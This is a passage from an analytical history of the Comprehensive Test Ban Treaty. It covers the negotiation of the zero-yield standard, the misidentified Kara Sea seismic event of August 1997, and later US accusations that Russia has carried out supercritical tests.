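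| France | 100 to 300 tons | Safety tests, perhaps one every five or ten years (until April 1995) |
| China | Officially zero; reportedly about 500 tons if there had to be a limit | Peaceful nuclear explosions, for example for mining (until June 1996) |

China's delegation wanted to prohibit any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", but it also wanted the nuclear powers to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil purposes under international monitoring. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology.

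None of the five defended its number openly in the conference, so the figures depend on what diplomats told outsiders. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) gives nearly the same figures, but Johnson's organisation, the Acronym Institute, published it, so it does not independently confirm them. ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, puts the American limit at four or five pounds and gives a joint range of 10 to 200 tons for Russia and France. The American figure is therefore well supported, and the Russian one fairly well. The upper French figure could be off by a hundred tons. The Chinese figure is what other delegations believed, since China refused to name one.

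### Why no single limit suited all five

The highest French figure was more than 160,000 times the American one. The five could not simply agree on a figure in between, because a laboratory learns different things at different yields. At a kilogram or two, it can check that an accident would not set off a weapon. At tens of tons, it can study part of the fission stage. At a few hundred tons, the fusion fuel that boosts a modern weapon begins to burn, and the laboratory learns something about whether the weapon would work. In a 1995 report quoted by UNIDIR, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought 100 to 200 tons would be enough for a partial check on new boosted designs.

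A limit of 1.8 kilograms would have suited the United States, which had the instruments to learn something from such small experiments and records of more than a thousand tests to compare them with. The other powers had less to gain. China feared that it lacked the technology for hydronuclear experiments, and the Acronym Institute thought China demanded a ban on any release of nuclear energy mainly to block a limit of a few kilograms. France wanted data to perfect its computer simulations. A limit high enough to supply those data would also have let every other nuclear power work on new designs, including China, which was still testing about twice a year.

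Britain and France met a similar objection when they proposed allowing safety tests. They argued that Russia and the United States had large, varied arsenals and could retire a doubtful weapon, while Britain and France could not. China, Russia and the United States opposed the idea. They appeared to share the non-nuclear states' worry that nobody could verify that a safety test was not also improving a design. India and Pakistan replied that a state should get rid of a weapon whose safety was in doubt. Britain and France gave up the proposal on 6 April 1995, just before the New York conference that was to decide the NPT's future.

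On the same day, Britain endorsed a text on the treaty's scope that Australia had proposed in March, and whose wording is now in Article I. But the British ambassador, Michael Weston, added that this should not stop the nuclear powers from maintaining "the safety and reliability" of their weapons, and other delegates took him to mean hydronuclear experiments. According to the Acronym Institute, negotiators in March 1995 considered the Australian wording broad enough to allow low-yield tests, but by that autumn they read it as a ban on all of them.

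### The 500-ton proposal and the JASON report

On 11 May 1995 the New York conference extended the NPT indefinitely. In return the nuclear powers accepted a 1996 target date for the test ban and promised "utmost restraint" until it entered into force. Four days later China exploded a device of roughly 100 kilotons at Lop Nur. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the South Pacific.

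In Washington, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reopened the argument over a yield limit and pressed for 500 tons, a compromise for those who had earlier wanted a kiloton. Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, supported them because he thought this limit could end the deadlock among the five nuclear powers. It would have been high enough to meet all five countries' demands. The Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the proposal. On 18 June the secretary of defense, William Perry, publicly acknowledged that the administration was considering yields from zero to "even several hundred tons".

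Bell had misjudged the states without nuclear weapons. According to UNIDIR's history, many of them would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments in mid-1994 to get a treaty before the NPT conference, but were no longer willing to after the conference, the Chinese test and the French announcement. Opposition to any permitted yield hardened at a meeting on the treaty's scope on 27 June 1995. The group of non-aligned states then declared that allowing low-yield tests by any technique would defeat the treaty's purposes. Egypt and Iran were also worried because some scientists outside government believed that Israel could already carry out hydronuclear experiments in laboratories and would benefit from an exemption.

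The Energy Department had meanwhile asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, how useful small tests were. The panel's unclassified summary appeared on 4 August 1995. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, judged that the United States could have high confidence in its weapons without further tests, then considered possible limits on testing.

In a 500-ton test, a laboratory can observe the boost gas igniting and beginning to burn in a weapon's primary, the fission device that sets off the rest. From this it can estimate how an identical primary would perform with full boosting. The panel agreed that such tests would add to confidence in a weapon whose ageing parts had been replaced with new ones. But laboratories would have to test the remade weapons themselves as they entered service over the decades. A few years of testing at the start of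 the treaty would improve the computer models but would not check any part made later. The panel therefore concluded that a useful programme at 500 tons would have to continue indefinitely, which would turn a comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty.

Drell and colleagues found that tests below the yield at which boosting starts would be of little value to the United States. Tests of up to 100 tons would give a partial and possibly misleading picture of performance. Hydronuclear tests, which they defined as those with yields below four pounds, would require such drastic changes to the primary's implosion that they were unlikely to reveal small losses of performance. At best they could confirm one-point safety, and the American arsenal did not need that confirmation. Correcting a serious fault in a weapon might require tests above ten kilotons, for which the country could withdraw from the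 treaty. The panel did want to keep experiments in which fissile material stays below criticality. It therefore recommended the same dividing line that the zero-yield standard later drew, based on what American laboratories needed.

These findings undercut the case for both the American limit and the Pentagon's. But the panel was judging only the United States, which had records of more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern weapons, and a policy of developing no new designs. A country with fewer records, or one that wanted a new low-yield weapon, could learn more from hundred-ton tests.

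### The decisions of August 1995

France was the first to accept zero yield. On 9 August a spokesman for its foreign ministry, Yves Doutrieux, said in an American radio interview that France would accept the Australian text. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero and ruled out hydronuclear testing, he confirmed "zero". The next day the French ambassador told the conference that France envisaged a "truly comprehensive prohibition". On 11 August Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

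Both governments were under heavy public pressure. Demonstrators had picketed French missions, shoppers in several countries were boycotting French wine, and French commandos had boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site on camera. In the United States, 137 members of Congress signed letters for a zero-yield treaty, and campaigners delivered more than 35,000 letters and messages from the public. Johnson gives these campaigns much of the credit. Her own institute took part in them, which is a reason for some caution, but the sequence of events supports her account. French diplomats have claimed that their government made the breakthrough. France did announce its position first, but only after its decision to resume testing had caused the crisis.

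Both governments protected their weapons programmes when they made these decisions. France kept its final series of tests, which prepared its laboratories to work without further testing, and had carried out six by the end of January 1996. Clinton attached six conditions, or "safeguards", to American membership. They included a well-funded programme for maintaining warheads without tests, the ability to resume testing, and a readiness to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a weapon vital to the American deterrent.

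Britain had no test site of its own and tested in Nevada, so it had little choice but to follow Clinton's decision, which it heard of just before he announced it. In September Weston told the conference that the treaty should not permit any test explosion involving a release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small".

### How Russia and China accepted zero

Russia resented the decision and took nine months to accept it formally. On 23 October 1995, Clinton announced after a summit that he and President Boris Yeltsin both supported a true zero-yield ban. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that Yeltsin had made the announcement, but according to UNIDIR's later history, he stood beside Clinton, nodding and smiling. At another summit in April 1996, Yeltsin himself said that all had agreed to ban "any size of test forever". On 14 May 1996, the Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, accepted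 the Australian text in Geneva and said that it would ban nuclear explosions "forever and without any 'thresholds'". He added conditions very similar to Clinton's.

China accepted the zero-yield ban in two steps. By the end of March 1996, Sha had welcomed the move to zero as something China had always advocated. He agreed to drop the phrase about releasing nuclear energy, since the other delegations now appeared to read the Australian text as a zero-yield ban. He insisted until June that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions, when China and Canada worked out a compromise. A future conference of the parties may consider allowing such explosions if a party asks, but any single party can block them because permission requires consensus at the conference and then a treaty amendment, also by consensus.

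In November 1995, before Russia or China had accepted a zero-yield ban, the US Energy Department announced that it would carry out subcritical experiments with plutonium in Nevada. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva. The announcement was clumsy diplomacy, but because of it, the states that signed the treaty in September 1996 knew that the United States believed the ban allowed such experiments.

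### Whether the powers share a definition

The treaty does not define "explosion", although India proposed a definition in June 1995. India's definition would have prohibited any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fissile material with chemical explosives. Western diplomats derided the draft, partly because of flaws in its wording, and preferred to leave the term undefined and rely on an informal understanding of what it meant. Taken literally, India's text would also have banned most subcritical experiments, since they release a little fission energy.

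The American government maintains that the understanding is precise. State Department fact sheets quoted in Rusten (2026), *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, describe a prohibited explosion as "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* likewise holds that all the major negotiating parties read the ban as covering supercritical hydronuclear tests and allowing subcritical ones. The fact sheets are good evidence of the American position but weaker evidence of anyone else's, since one party to the dispute wrote them and the one Rusten cites dates from 2011, fifteen years after the signing.

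Statements by the other governments are stronger evidence. Berdennikov's is the most important Russian statement from the negotiations, because he made it formally, on instructions, nine months after Clinton had explained what the United States meant by zero. But its wording is not conclusive. He also claimed that Russia had always opposed thresholds, which surprised colleagues who knew that it had sought one of ten tons. The American delegation had similarly rejected a threshold treaty while counting a yield of 1.8 kilograms as zero. Both governments had thus used the language of a total ban while planning to continue small experiments, so that language alone cannot establish that they had dropped those plans.

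Later statements also do not specify when an experiment becomes an explosion. In 2016 the five powers declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In 2017 a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, wrote in an essay with the head of the CTBTO that Article I prohibits nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". An official who followed the Russian usage, which treated hydronuclear experiments as laboratory work, could sincerely sign both texts and still permit an experiment with a yield of a few kilograms.

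The Russian foreign ministry was more specific in 2000, when parliament considered ratifying the treaty. Yuri Kapralov, a ministry official, told deputies that hydronuclear tests that release fission energy would directly contradict the treaty. This is the best evidence that Moscow shared the American reading, because Kapralov named the experiments in dispute and was explaining to Russian legislators what Russia would give up. However, his statement to parliament is not a term of the treaty, and Russia has since withdrawn its ratification.

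There is less evidence for China, but it supports the same conclusion. China's original proposal to ban any release of nuclear energy was, on its face, stricter than the zero-yield standard, and Sha withdrew that wording only once he thought that others accepted zero. Even if China made the proposal for tactical reasons, it would struggle to argue now that it had reserved a right to small tests.

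Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows an interpreter to consult a treaty's preparatory work, and the circumstances in which states concluded it, when the wording is ambiguous. In this case, the circumstances favour the American reading. The five nuclear-weapon states had spent more than a year arguing about hydronuclear experiments in particular, and Russia and China accepted the Australian text after France and the United States had publicly given those experiments up. This argument is harder to make because the five states did much of their arguing in private.

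That difficulty came up in October 1999, when the US Senate debated ratification. Some critics doubted that Russia had committed itself to a ban on hydronuclear experiments. Stephen Ledogar, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, testified that Russia and the other nuclear powers had made that commitment and that the negotiating record proved it. He knew the classified exchanges, but he was also defending a treaty he had helped negotiate, and the public could not check all his evidence. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. According to the Arms Control Association, the debate centred on whether the United States could maintain its warheads without tests and whether the unfinished monitoring network would detect cheating, so the vote is weak evidence about the definition.

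Critics made their argument about the definition more fully ten years later, in the 2009 final report of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel under William Perry that could not agree on ratification. The members who opposed the treaty argued that, without an agreed definition, other countries could read the ban more loosely than the United States does and test at yields of up to hundreds of tons. They added that Russia, and possibly China, were apparently already conducting low-yield tests. The treaty does lack an agreed definition, but the published passage gives no evidence for the tests. Even if they took place, they would not show that either country reads the ban differently, because a state may break a rule it understands. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), a sceptical assessment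 that cites the commission, points out that Russia sees nuclear weapons partly as a way to offset stronger American and Chinese conventional forces. That could be a motive for testing, but it doesn't show how Russia reads Article I.

American accusers have not always claimed that the readings differ. In 2019 Tim Morrison, a National Security Council official, said that Russia had acted contrary to "its own statements regarding the scope of its obligations", according to the Arms Control Association. If he was right, Russia accepted the standard and violated it, whereas the commission's sceptics suggest that Russia may never have accepted it. Evidence for one charge can weaken the other.

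Russia and China both disclaimed any threshold in their formal statements of 1996, which rules out the commission's example of tests at hundreds of tons. The case for a shared reading is also strong for experiments of a few grams or kilograms, but it relies on context and on statements outside the treaty. Even Rusten, who writes that the negotiators agreed on the definition, recommends that the United States, Russia and China confirm that they follow the zero-yield standard and discuss how each interprets its own moratorium.

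### The case for a numerical limit

A stated limit might have avoided this uncertainty. Its supporters could argue that a ban on something nobody can detect is unenforceable, whereas governments can at least measure a yield and compare it with a limit. In 1994 advocates of hydronuclear experiments cited the difficulty of verifying very small yields as a reason to permit them, and from January 1995 opponents cited it as a reason to forbid them. The opponents pointed out that if the treaty allowed supercritical experiments with yields equivalent to a kilogram of TNT, a test site could lawfully contain many tunnels, explosives and fissile material, and an outsider could hardly tell preparations for a permitted experiment from preparations for a forbidden test.

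How much easier a yield limit would be to verify than a zero-yield ban depends on the level of the limit. Distant seismometers could help enforce a limit of several hundred tons, although countries could still cheat by decoupling. The seismometers would be no more useful for a limit of 1.8 kilograms than for zero, since 500 tons is nearly 280,000 times as much. Drell and colleagues noted that a very low limit would require cooperative on-site monitoring, such as neutron measurements, and thought that inspectors could do this without learning weapon secrets.

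A numerical yield limit is easier to verify than zero yield if inspectors can place instruments in the test tunnel. They could estimate the number of fissions from neutron counts and compare it with the number the limit allows. For a limit of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Under the zero-yield standard, they must determine whether the chain reaction grew, which the total energy released does not always show. For this reason, some current proposals for on-site checks return to a yield limit. But in 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states had not agreed to allow instruments in their tunnels, and without them a low limit would have been as hard to police as zero.

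Experience with an earlier limit was also discouraging. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Seismometers all over the world record explosions of that size, but estimating whether one was just under or just over the limit led to disputes. The Reagan administration rejected the treaty because it doubted that compliance could be verified. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments began negotiating new verification protocols in 1987, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

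The political objection to a yield limit was that it would have made some nuclear testing legal. Any limit that all five nuclear-weapon states could accept was high enough for weapons development, and the non-nuclear states had just agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely because they expected a real ban. A limit of a few kilograms would have weakened the ban less, but the treaty would still have allowed a kind of nuclear testing that only the most advanced laboratories could exploit. After the JASON report, the United States had little technical reason to accept these drawbacks.

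## The Kara Sea event of August 1997

The first American accusation that Russia had violated the new treaty was wrong. It came less than a year after the signing. On 16 August 1997 seismometers in northern Europe recorded a small disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Khalturin and colleagues count 130 Soviet nuclear tests between 1955 and 1990. Two days later the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear device there. The disturbance, of about magnitude 3.5, came from beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and was almost certainly an earthquake. But Russia had also been conducting experiments at the site that month, and their nature could not be determined from seismic data.

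### The alarm in Washington

American intelligence agencies were already suspicious of the site. Satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground and cables running from the holes to nearby buildings, and Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, had recently visited. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a Washington Post reconstruction, quotes an analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier test preparations. A US Air Force aircraft with radiation detectors flew downwind of the site on 14 August but found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

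The Air Force passed the seismic data to the CIA on 18 August, and about ten specialists from several agencies met to examine them. They discarded the records from a Russian and a Swedish station because they considered the instruments poorly calibrated. They judged from the remaining records that the event had probably happened at sea but could have happened at the test site. The alert to policymakers left out this uncertainty. It placed the event at the site and, through an error that officials could not explain, gave the coordinates of an earlier Soviet test.

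The United States complained formally to Moscow on 20 August. A week later it announced that a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the Russian test range. The Washington Times then quoted Pentagon officials who had "high confidence" that the event was a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons.

That range was probably too high even if the event had been an explosion. Press reports put the magnitude between 3.3 and 3.8, according to the Arms Control Association, and the bulletin of the treaty's prototype data centre gave 3.9, an average from two stations. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes (1997), explains why such averages overstate the magnitude of small events. Usually only the stations that receive unusually strong waves from a region record its small events, and the data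 centre did not correct for this. Sykes compared the waves at three Scandinavian stations with those from an earlier earthquake of known magnitude and obtained 3.25. By the National Research Council's formula, an explosion of magnitude 3.9 would have a yield of about 280 tons, one of 3.5 about 110 tons and one of 3.25 about 60 tons.

### How seismologists located the event

Richards and Kim (1997) report in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, a commentary in *Nature*, that computers at the prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, placed the event in the Kara Sea about an hour after it happened. This first location was roughly right. The computers produced it without data from the nearest station in the treaty's network, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, which was out of service for repairs.

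To find how far away an event is, a seismologist measures the delay between the compressional waves and the slower shear waves:

Δt = d(1/v_S − 1/v_P),

where d is the distance and v_S and v_P are the speeds of the shear and compressional waves. These waves travelled mostly through the top of the Earth's mantle, at about 4.6 and 8 kilometres per second, so each additional second of delay meant roughly 10 kilometres of additional distance.

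The delay at one station gives the distance to an event but not its direction, so the event could lie anywhere on a circle around the station. Van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, trace much of the American mistake to this limitation. The United States used FINES, an array in Finland, to monitor the test site. The site and the epicentre happen to be almost the same distance from FINES, about 1,800 kilometres, so the delay there on 16 August looked nearly the same as the delay from the last Soviet nuclear test, on 24 October 1990. With so many other records excluded, the area of possible locations included both the Kara Sea and the test site.

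Records from Kevo, another station in Finland, were enough to rule out the test site. Kevo did not belong to the treaty's network, but it had recorded the 1990 test. The delay on 16 August was about eight seconds longer, which put the event about 80 kilometres farther from Kevo than the 1990 test. That was the minimum distance between the two locations, because Kevo's record showed only how far each was from Kevo. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a technical report in the US Energy Department's collection, also used the delay at a station on Spitsbergen and placed the event more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

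Norwegian scientists reached the same conclusion within days. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR sent the Pentagon a long fax on 21 August, reporting that the event was offshore and at least 100 kilometres from the test site. According to Sykes, the fax had been in the Pentagon's test-ban office for a week when the Washington Times published its story.

The wrong estimate of the location came after a nearly correct one. The distances are measured from the position of the 1990 test.

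| Date in 1997 | Estimate | Distance from the test site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Data centre's automatic list | about 110 km | Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues |
| 18 August | CIA alert | at the site | Smith |
| a few days after the event | Data centre's reviewed bulletin | about 120 km | Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues |
| 4 September | US Air Force report | about 130 km | Sykes |
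| November | NORSAR's best estimate | about 130 km | Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues |

Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, give the coordinates behind three of these estimates. They also write that the data centre's first analysis allowed for a location on land, which is hard to reconcile with the offshore automatic coordinates they print. Richards and Kim found that the location's margins of error lay entirely within the Kara Sea under several models of the Earth's structure.

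### Earthquake or explosion

An offshore location ruled out a test at the Russian site but not an explosion at sea. Richards and Kim argue that a nuclear test at sea was not credible without other evidence. The water is about 400 metres deep, so putting a device under the seabed would have required a vast drilling operation. An explosion in the water could have been picked up by underwater microphones or released radioactivity into the air. According to Smith, the CIA spent two months looking for drilling, blast sounds and radioactivity, and found none.

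The relative strength of the waves also suggested an earthquake. Richards and Kim compared the compressional and shear waves recorded at Kevo over a range of frequencies, for the August event and for a few Soviet nuclear tests. The August event produced much stronger shear waves relative to its compressional waves than the tests did, as earthquakes elsewhere do. But they had no Kevo recording of a confirmed local earthquake for comparison.

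The most serious challenge to this comparison came from NORSAR, whose estimate of the event's location had helped to discredit the accusation. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, found that the ratio of compressional to shear waves was too unstable in this region to identify a small event. For one Soviet test in 1977, the ratio varied about tenfold between sensors of the same Norwegian array, none more than about 100 kilometres apart. It also tended to be higher for larger explosions. The 1990 test was two units of magnitude larger than the August event, so its higher ratio might partly reflect its size. At another station, two mine blasts from the same district gave very different ratios, and the August event's ratio fell between them.

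Much of this evidence comes from waves of 1 to 3 hertz, where seismologists already knew the method worked poorly. The Kevo comparison used higher frequencies, at which Ringdal and Kremenetskaya found less variation. But when they compared a nuclear explosion and an earthquake on Russia's Kola Peninsula at 3 to 5 hertz, the difference was still slight. The wave ratio therefore favours an earthquake but is not conclusive by itself.

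A second shock was better evidence of an earthquake. In records from an array on Spitsbergen, NORSAR's analysts found a magnitude 2.6 event from the same area, a little more than four hours after the first. Records from Amderma, a Russian station on the mainland to the south, confirmed it, and the two events had very similar waves. Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, but a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not have produced one large enough to detect. The analysts found no further shocks in the following two weeks. Sykes reports that some people who still suspected a test proposed that Russia had planted two nuclear devices in the seabed and fired them four hours apart, which would have required drilling that nobody had seen.

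Seismologists could compare the event with an earlier one of magnitude 4.3, which occurred on 1 August 1986 about 60 kilometres from the 1997 epicentre. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, identified it as an earthquake 24 kilometres down, far deeper than anyone can drill. British government scientists told the Pentagon in September 1997 that the new event had a similar location and mechanism. Richards and Kim also compared the two events and found that the waves from the 1997 event supported an earthquake. But a single confirmed earthquake gave little basis for comparison, and an intelligence official said the CIA hesitated to call the new event an earthquake because there were so few earlier examples. A larger earthquake, of magnitude 4.5, occurred in the region in October 2010, according to *The October 11, 2010 Novaya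 Zemlya Earthquake* (2016).

The depth of the 1997 event was harder to determine. Analysts had too little data to calculate it, so they fixed it at zero. This led to a mistaken Pentagon claim that the event had happened at zero depth and so could not be an earthquake. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, later reread all the records they could find and used 23 stations. They concluded that the source was at least 10 kilometres deep and most likely 20 to 30, which is too deep for a bomb. They also found no sign of the repeated pulses that an underwater explosion makes as its gas bubble expands and collapses. Their depth estimate relies heavily on Amderma, the nearest station, because the calculation was reliable only when it included both kinds of wave recorded there. But two methods of calculation gave consistent results.

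Their result also weakens the last piece of evidence for an explosion. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya had calculated that the event began within a second of a whole minute, as a planned explosion might. A natural event would do so by chance about one time in thirty. But they had assumed a source at the surface, and a source 20 kilometres down would change the calculated starting time by roughly two seconds.

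Researchers outside the American government could check its claim because many of the records, including Kevo's, were public. University seismologists faxed seismograms to one another to judge for themselves, as one of them recounted in the Los Angeles Times piece *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*. The data centre could not contradict the accusation, because the treaty leaves it to governments to judge what an event was. Its director had planned to present its analysis at a scientific meeting in September, but Defense Department officials objected and the organisers cancelled the talk.

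The earthquake's location under the sea made it much easier to distinguish from a nuclear test. If it had struck beneath the test site, its location would have added to the suspicion, and seismologists would have had to rely on the disputed wave ratio, the aftershock and an uncertain depth. Earthquakes do occur at test sites, as one of about magnitude 4 did at the American site in Nevada on 12 September 1997.

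### The CIA's outside panel

The American government was slow to withdraw its accusation. In early September the CIA's committee reported in secret that the event had occurred at sea and was unrelated to the activity at the site. But in mid-October Robert Bell of the National Security Council told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive".

By then George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was turning to outside experts. His panel consisted of Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the agency; Sidney Drell, who had led the JASON study of 1995; Roger Hagengruber of the Sandia weapons laboratory; and the seismologist Eugene Herrin. The CIA summarised their findings on 4 November in *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997). The panel judged that the seismic event was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the work at the test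 site. But experts could not say with certainty from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

Many seismologists thought the panel's wording was too timid. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) contrasts it with Sykes's report of a strong consensus among American, British, Norwegian and Canadian experts. Herrin himself had told Smith in October that the event was an earthquake and not ambiguous. But the panel's wording was defensible at the time. In the same month, Ringdal and colleagues, who had no reason to protect the CIA, also wrote that the data did not support a firm conclusion, though the location suggested an earthquake. Stronger evidence on depth came more than four years later.

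### What Russia was doing at the site

The panel considered the activity on land separately and agreed with the CIA that Russia had conducted "nuclear weapons-related experiments" at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. The published summary does not say whether any of them became supercritical, which would have violated the zero-yield standard.

Russian officials denied any violation, but their accounts were not entirely consistent. Mikhailov told a Russian news agency on 29 August that the test site had closed, according to the Arms Control Association. His ministry's spokesman, Vladislav Petrov, told the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1997) that "current activities" there complied with the treaty and released no radiation. Russia later told Washington that it had carried out weapon experiments without nuclear fission. Press reports cited by Sykes described Russian preparations for subcritical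 experiments with fissile material.

Subcritical experiments would account for all the activity in the satellite images. Van der Vink and colleagues explain that the preparations and safety procedures for such an experiment are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test. A supercritical experiment with a yield of a few kilograms would look the same from above. The aircraft's failure to find radioactivity would not rule one out either, since a sealed steel vessel could contain the fission products.

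The seismic records set only a loose upper limit on the yield of any explosion at the test site. Analysts could see the magnitude 2.6 aftershock clearly, so they would probably also have noticed an ordinary underground explosion of that magnitude at the site. By the National Research Council's formula, such an explosion would have a yield of about 14 tons. Analysts could have missed a much smaller explosion, or a somewhat larger one in a cavity.

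This limit explains why people drew opposite lessons from the same event. Richards and Kim concluded that seismologists could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower, which they equated with about 50 tons for an ordinary underground explosion. The panel concluded that the episode showed how hard it was to identify tests "with very low yields". Both conclusions are sound, because they concern explosions of different sizes. Later American accusations about Novaya Zemlya concern the smaller explosions.

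Observers at the Russian test site might have reduced the uncertainty, but the U.S. government did not want observers at its own site. The United States carried out two subcritical experiments in Nevada in 1997. Arms control groups suggested inviting international observers to reassure other countries. A senior Pentagon official rejected the idea as unnecessary, too expensive for its benefits and "not prudent".

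## The American claim that Russia has carried out supercritical tests

Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of secretly conducting nuclear experiments that break the zero-yield standard, but it has published no date, yield or measurement for any of them. Russia denies the charge. The alleged explosions seem to be far smaller than the one the CIA thought it had found in 1997, and probably too small for distant seismometers to detect. Outsiders must rely mainly on the wording of the accusation, which American officials have changed several times.

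Suspicion of the Novaya Zemlya test site had continued after the Kara Sea episode. In 2002 Bush administration officials briefed Congress on intelligence that Russia was preparing to resume testing, according to a New York Times report cited in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019). But in December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a congressional committee that North Korea was the only state to have tested with a nuclear yield "within this century".

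### General Ashley's speech

Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, who led the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), made the accusation on 29 May 2019 at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. In prepared remarks he said that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the zero-yield standard. He added that Russia's testing activities would help it improve its weapons.

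*The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*, the transcript published by Heinrichs, shows that Ashley claimed less when the audience questioned him. Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal asked whether Russia was only equipped to exceed zero yield or was actually doing so. Ashley twice answered that he believed Russia had the capability. When Gordon asked whether the yields were a few pounds of TNT or something larger, Ashley said he could not quantify them. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, asked whether Russia had violated the treaty or only had facilities that would let it do so. Ashley did not answer that question, but said that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield language. He acknowledged that he had not read the 2017 essay in which Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, wrote that the treaty bans explosions of any yield.

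Two officials on the next panel repeated the stronger claim. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that the Russians were "probably engaged in that sort of testing". Tim Morrison of the National Security Council said that Russia had taken "actions - not preparations, actions".

On 13 June the Defense Intelligence Agency dropped the word "probably". In its *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley’s Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019), it said that the American government, including its intelligence agencies, had assessed that Russia "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*, it remained unclear whether the agencies had made the assessment jointly, how confident they were, and whether they had new intelligence or a new interpretation of old intelligence.

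### The State Department's compliance reports

The State Department reports every year on how well other countries keep their arms control commitments. Because the CTBT is not in force, the department judges Russia's testing against two other commitments. One is the moratorium that Russia declared in 1991 and renewed in 1996. The other is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is in force and requires Russia and the United States to notify each other of planned tests.

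The protocol to the 1974 treaty defines an explosion as a release of nuclear energy from the "explosive canister", the container around the device. The United States takes this to mean that the canister must physically break. On that reading, Russia does not have to announce a supercritical experiment under the treaty if the vessel stays intact, even though the experiment violates the zero-yield standard.

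In its April 2019 compliance report, published a month before Ashley's speech, the State Department did not accuse Russia of breaking its moratorium. In August it published new wording, stating that Russia "probably conducted nuclear weapons-related tests" at Novaya Zemlya between 1995 and 2018, as quoted in Sputnik's *State Dept. Claims Russia May Have Conducted Nuclear Weapons-Related Tests* (2019). Whether these tests raised concerns under the 1974 treaty depended on their nature, which the department did not describe. The August wording was more cautious than the DIA's June statement.

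The department's 2020 report was firmer about the past. According to CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, it found that Russia had conducted "nuclear weapons experiments that have created nuclear yield" and were inconsistent with the American zero-yield standard. But it also said the United States did not know "how many, if any," supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. Russia might also be testing in a way that released nuclear energy from the canister, which would have required notification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, the department appeared to be retreating from earlier claims. The two findings are compatible because the first covers the whole period and the second covers only 2019. Together they suggest that American intelligence had no reliable way to count such experiments, even at a site it had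 watched for decades.

The Biden administration repeated the accusation in its first report, in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. By April 2025, the U.S. State Department was using the more exact term "supercritical". Its *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* contains no new finding for 2024 but notes that earlier editions had assessed that Russia conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests" after 1996. The change matters because permitted subcritical experiments also create a little nuclear yield.

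DiNanno, by then under secretary of state, repeated the charge at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. His speech, reproduced in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, contains one sentence about Russian supercritical tests. It refers back to the compliance reports but gives no date or yield. Eleven days later, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, his colleague Christopher Yeaw went further and said Russia and China were "conducting the tests again". The State Department's latest findings on Russia, from ten months earlier, had not mentioned any recent test.

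| Date | Speaker or document | Claim about Russia | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2019 | Ashley | "Probably" not keeping to zero yield | Whether any test had happened |
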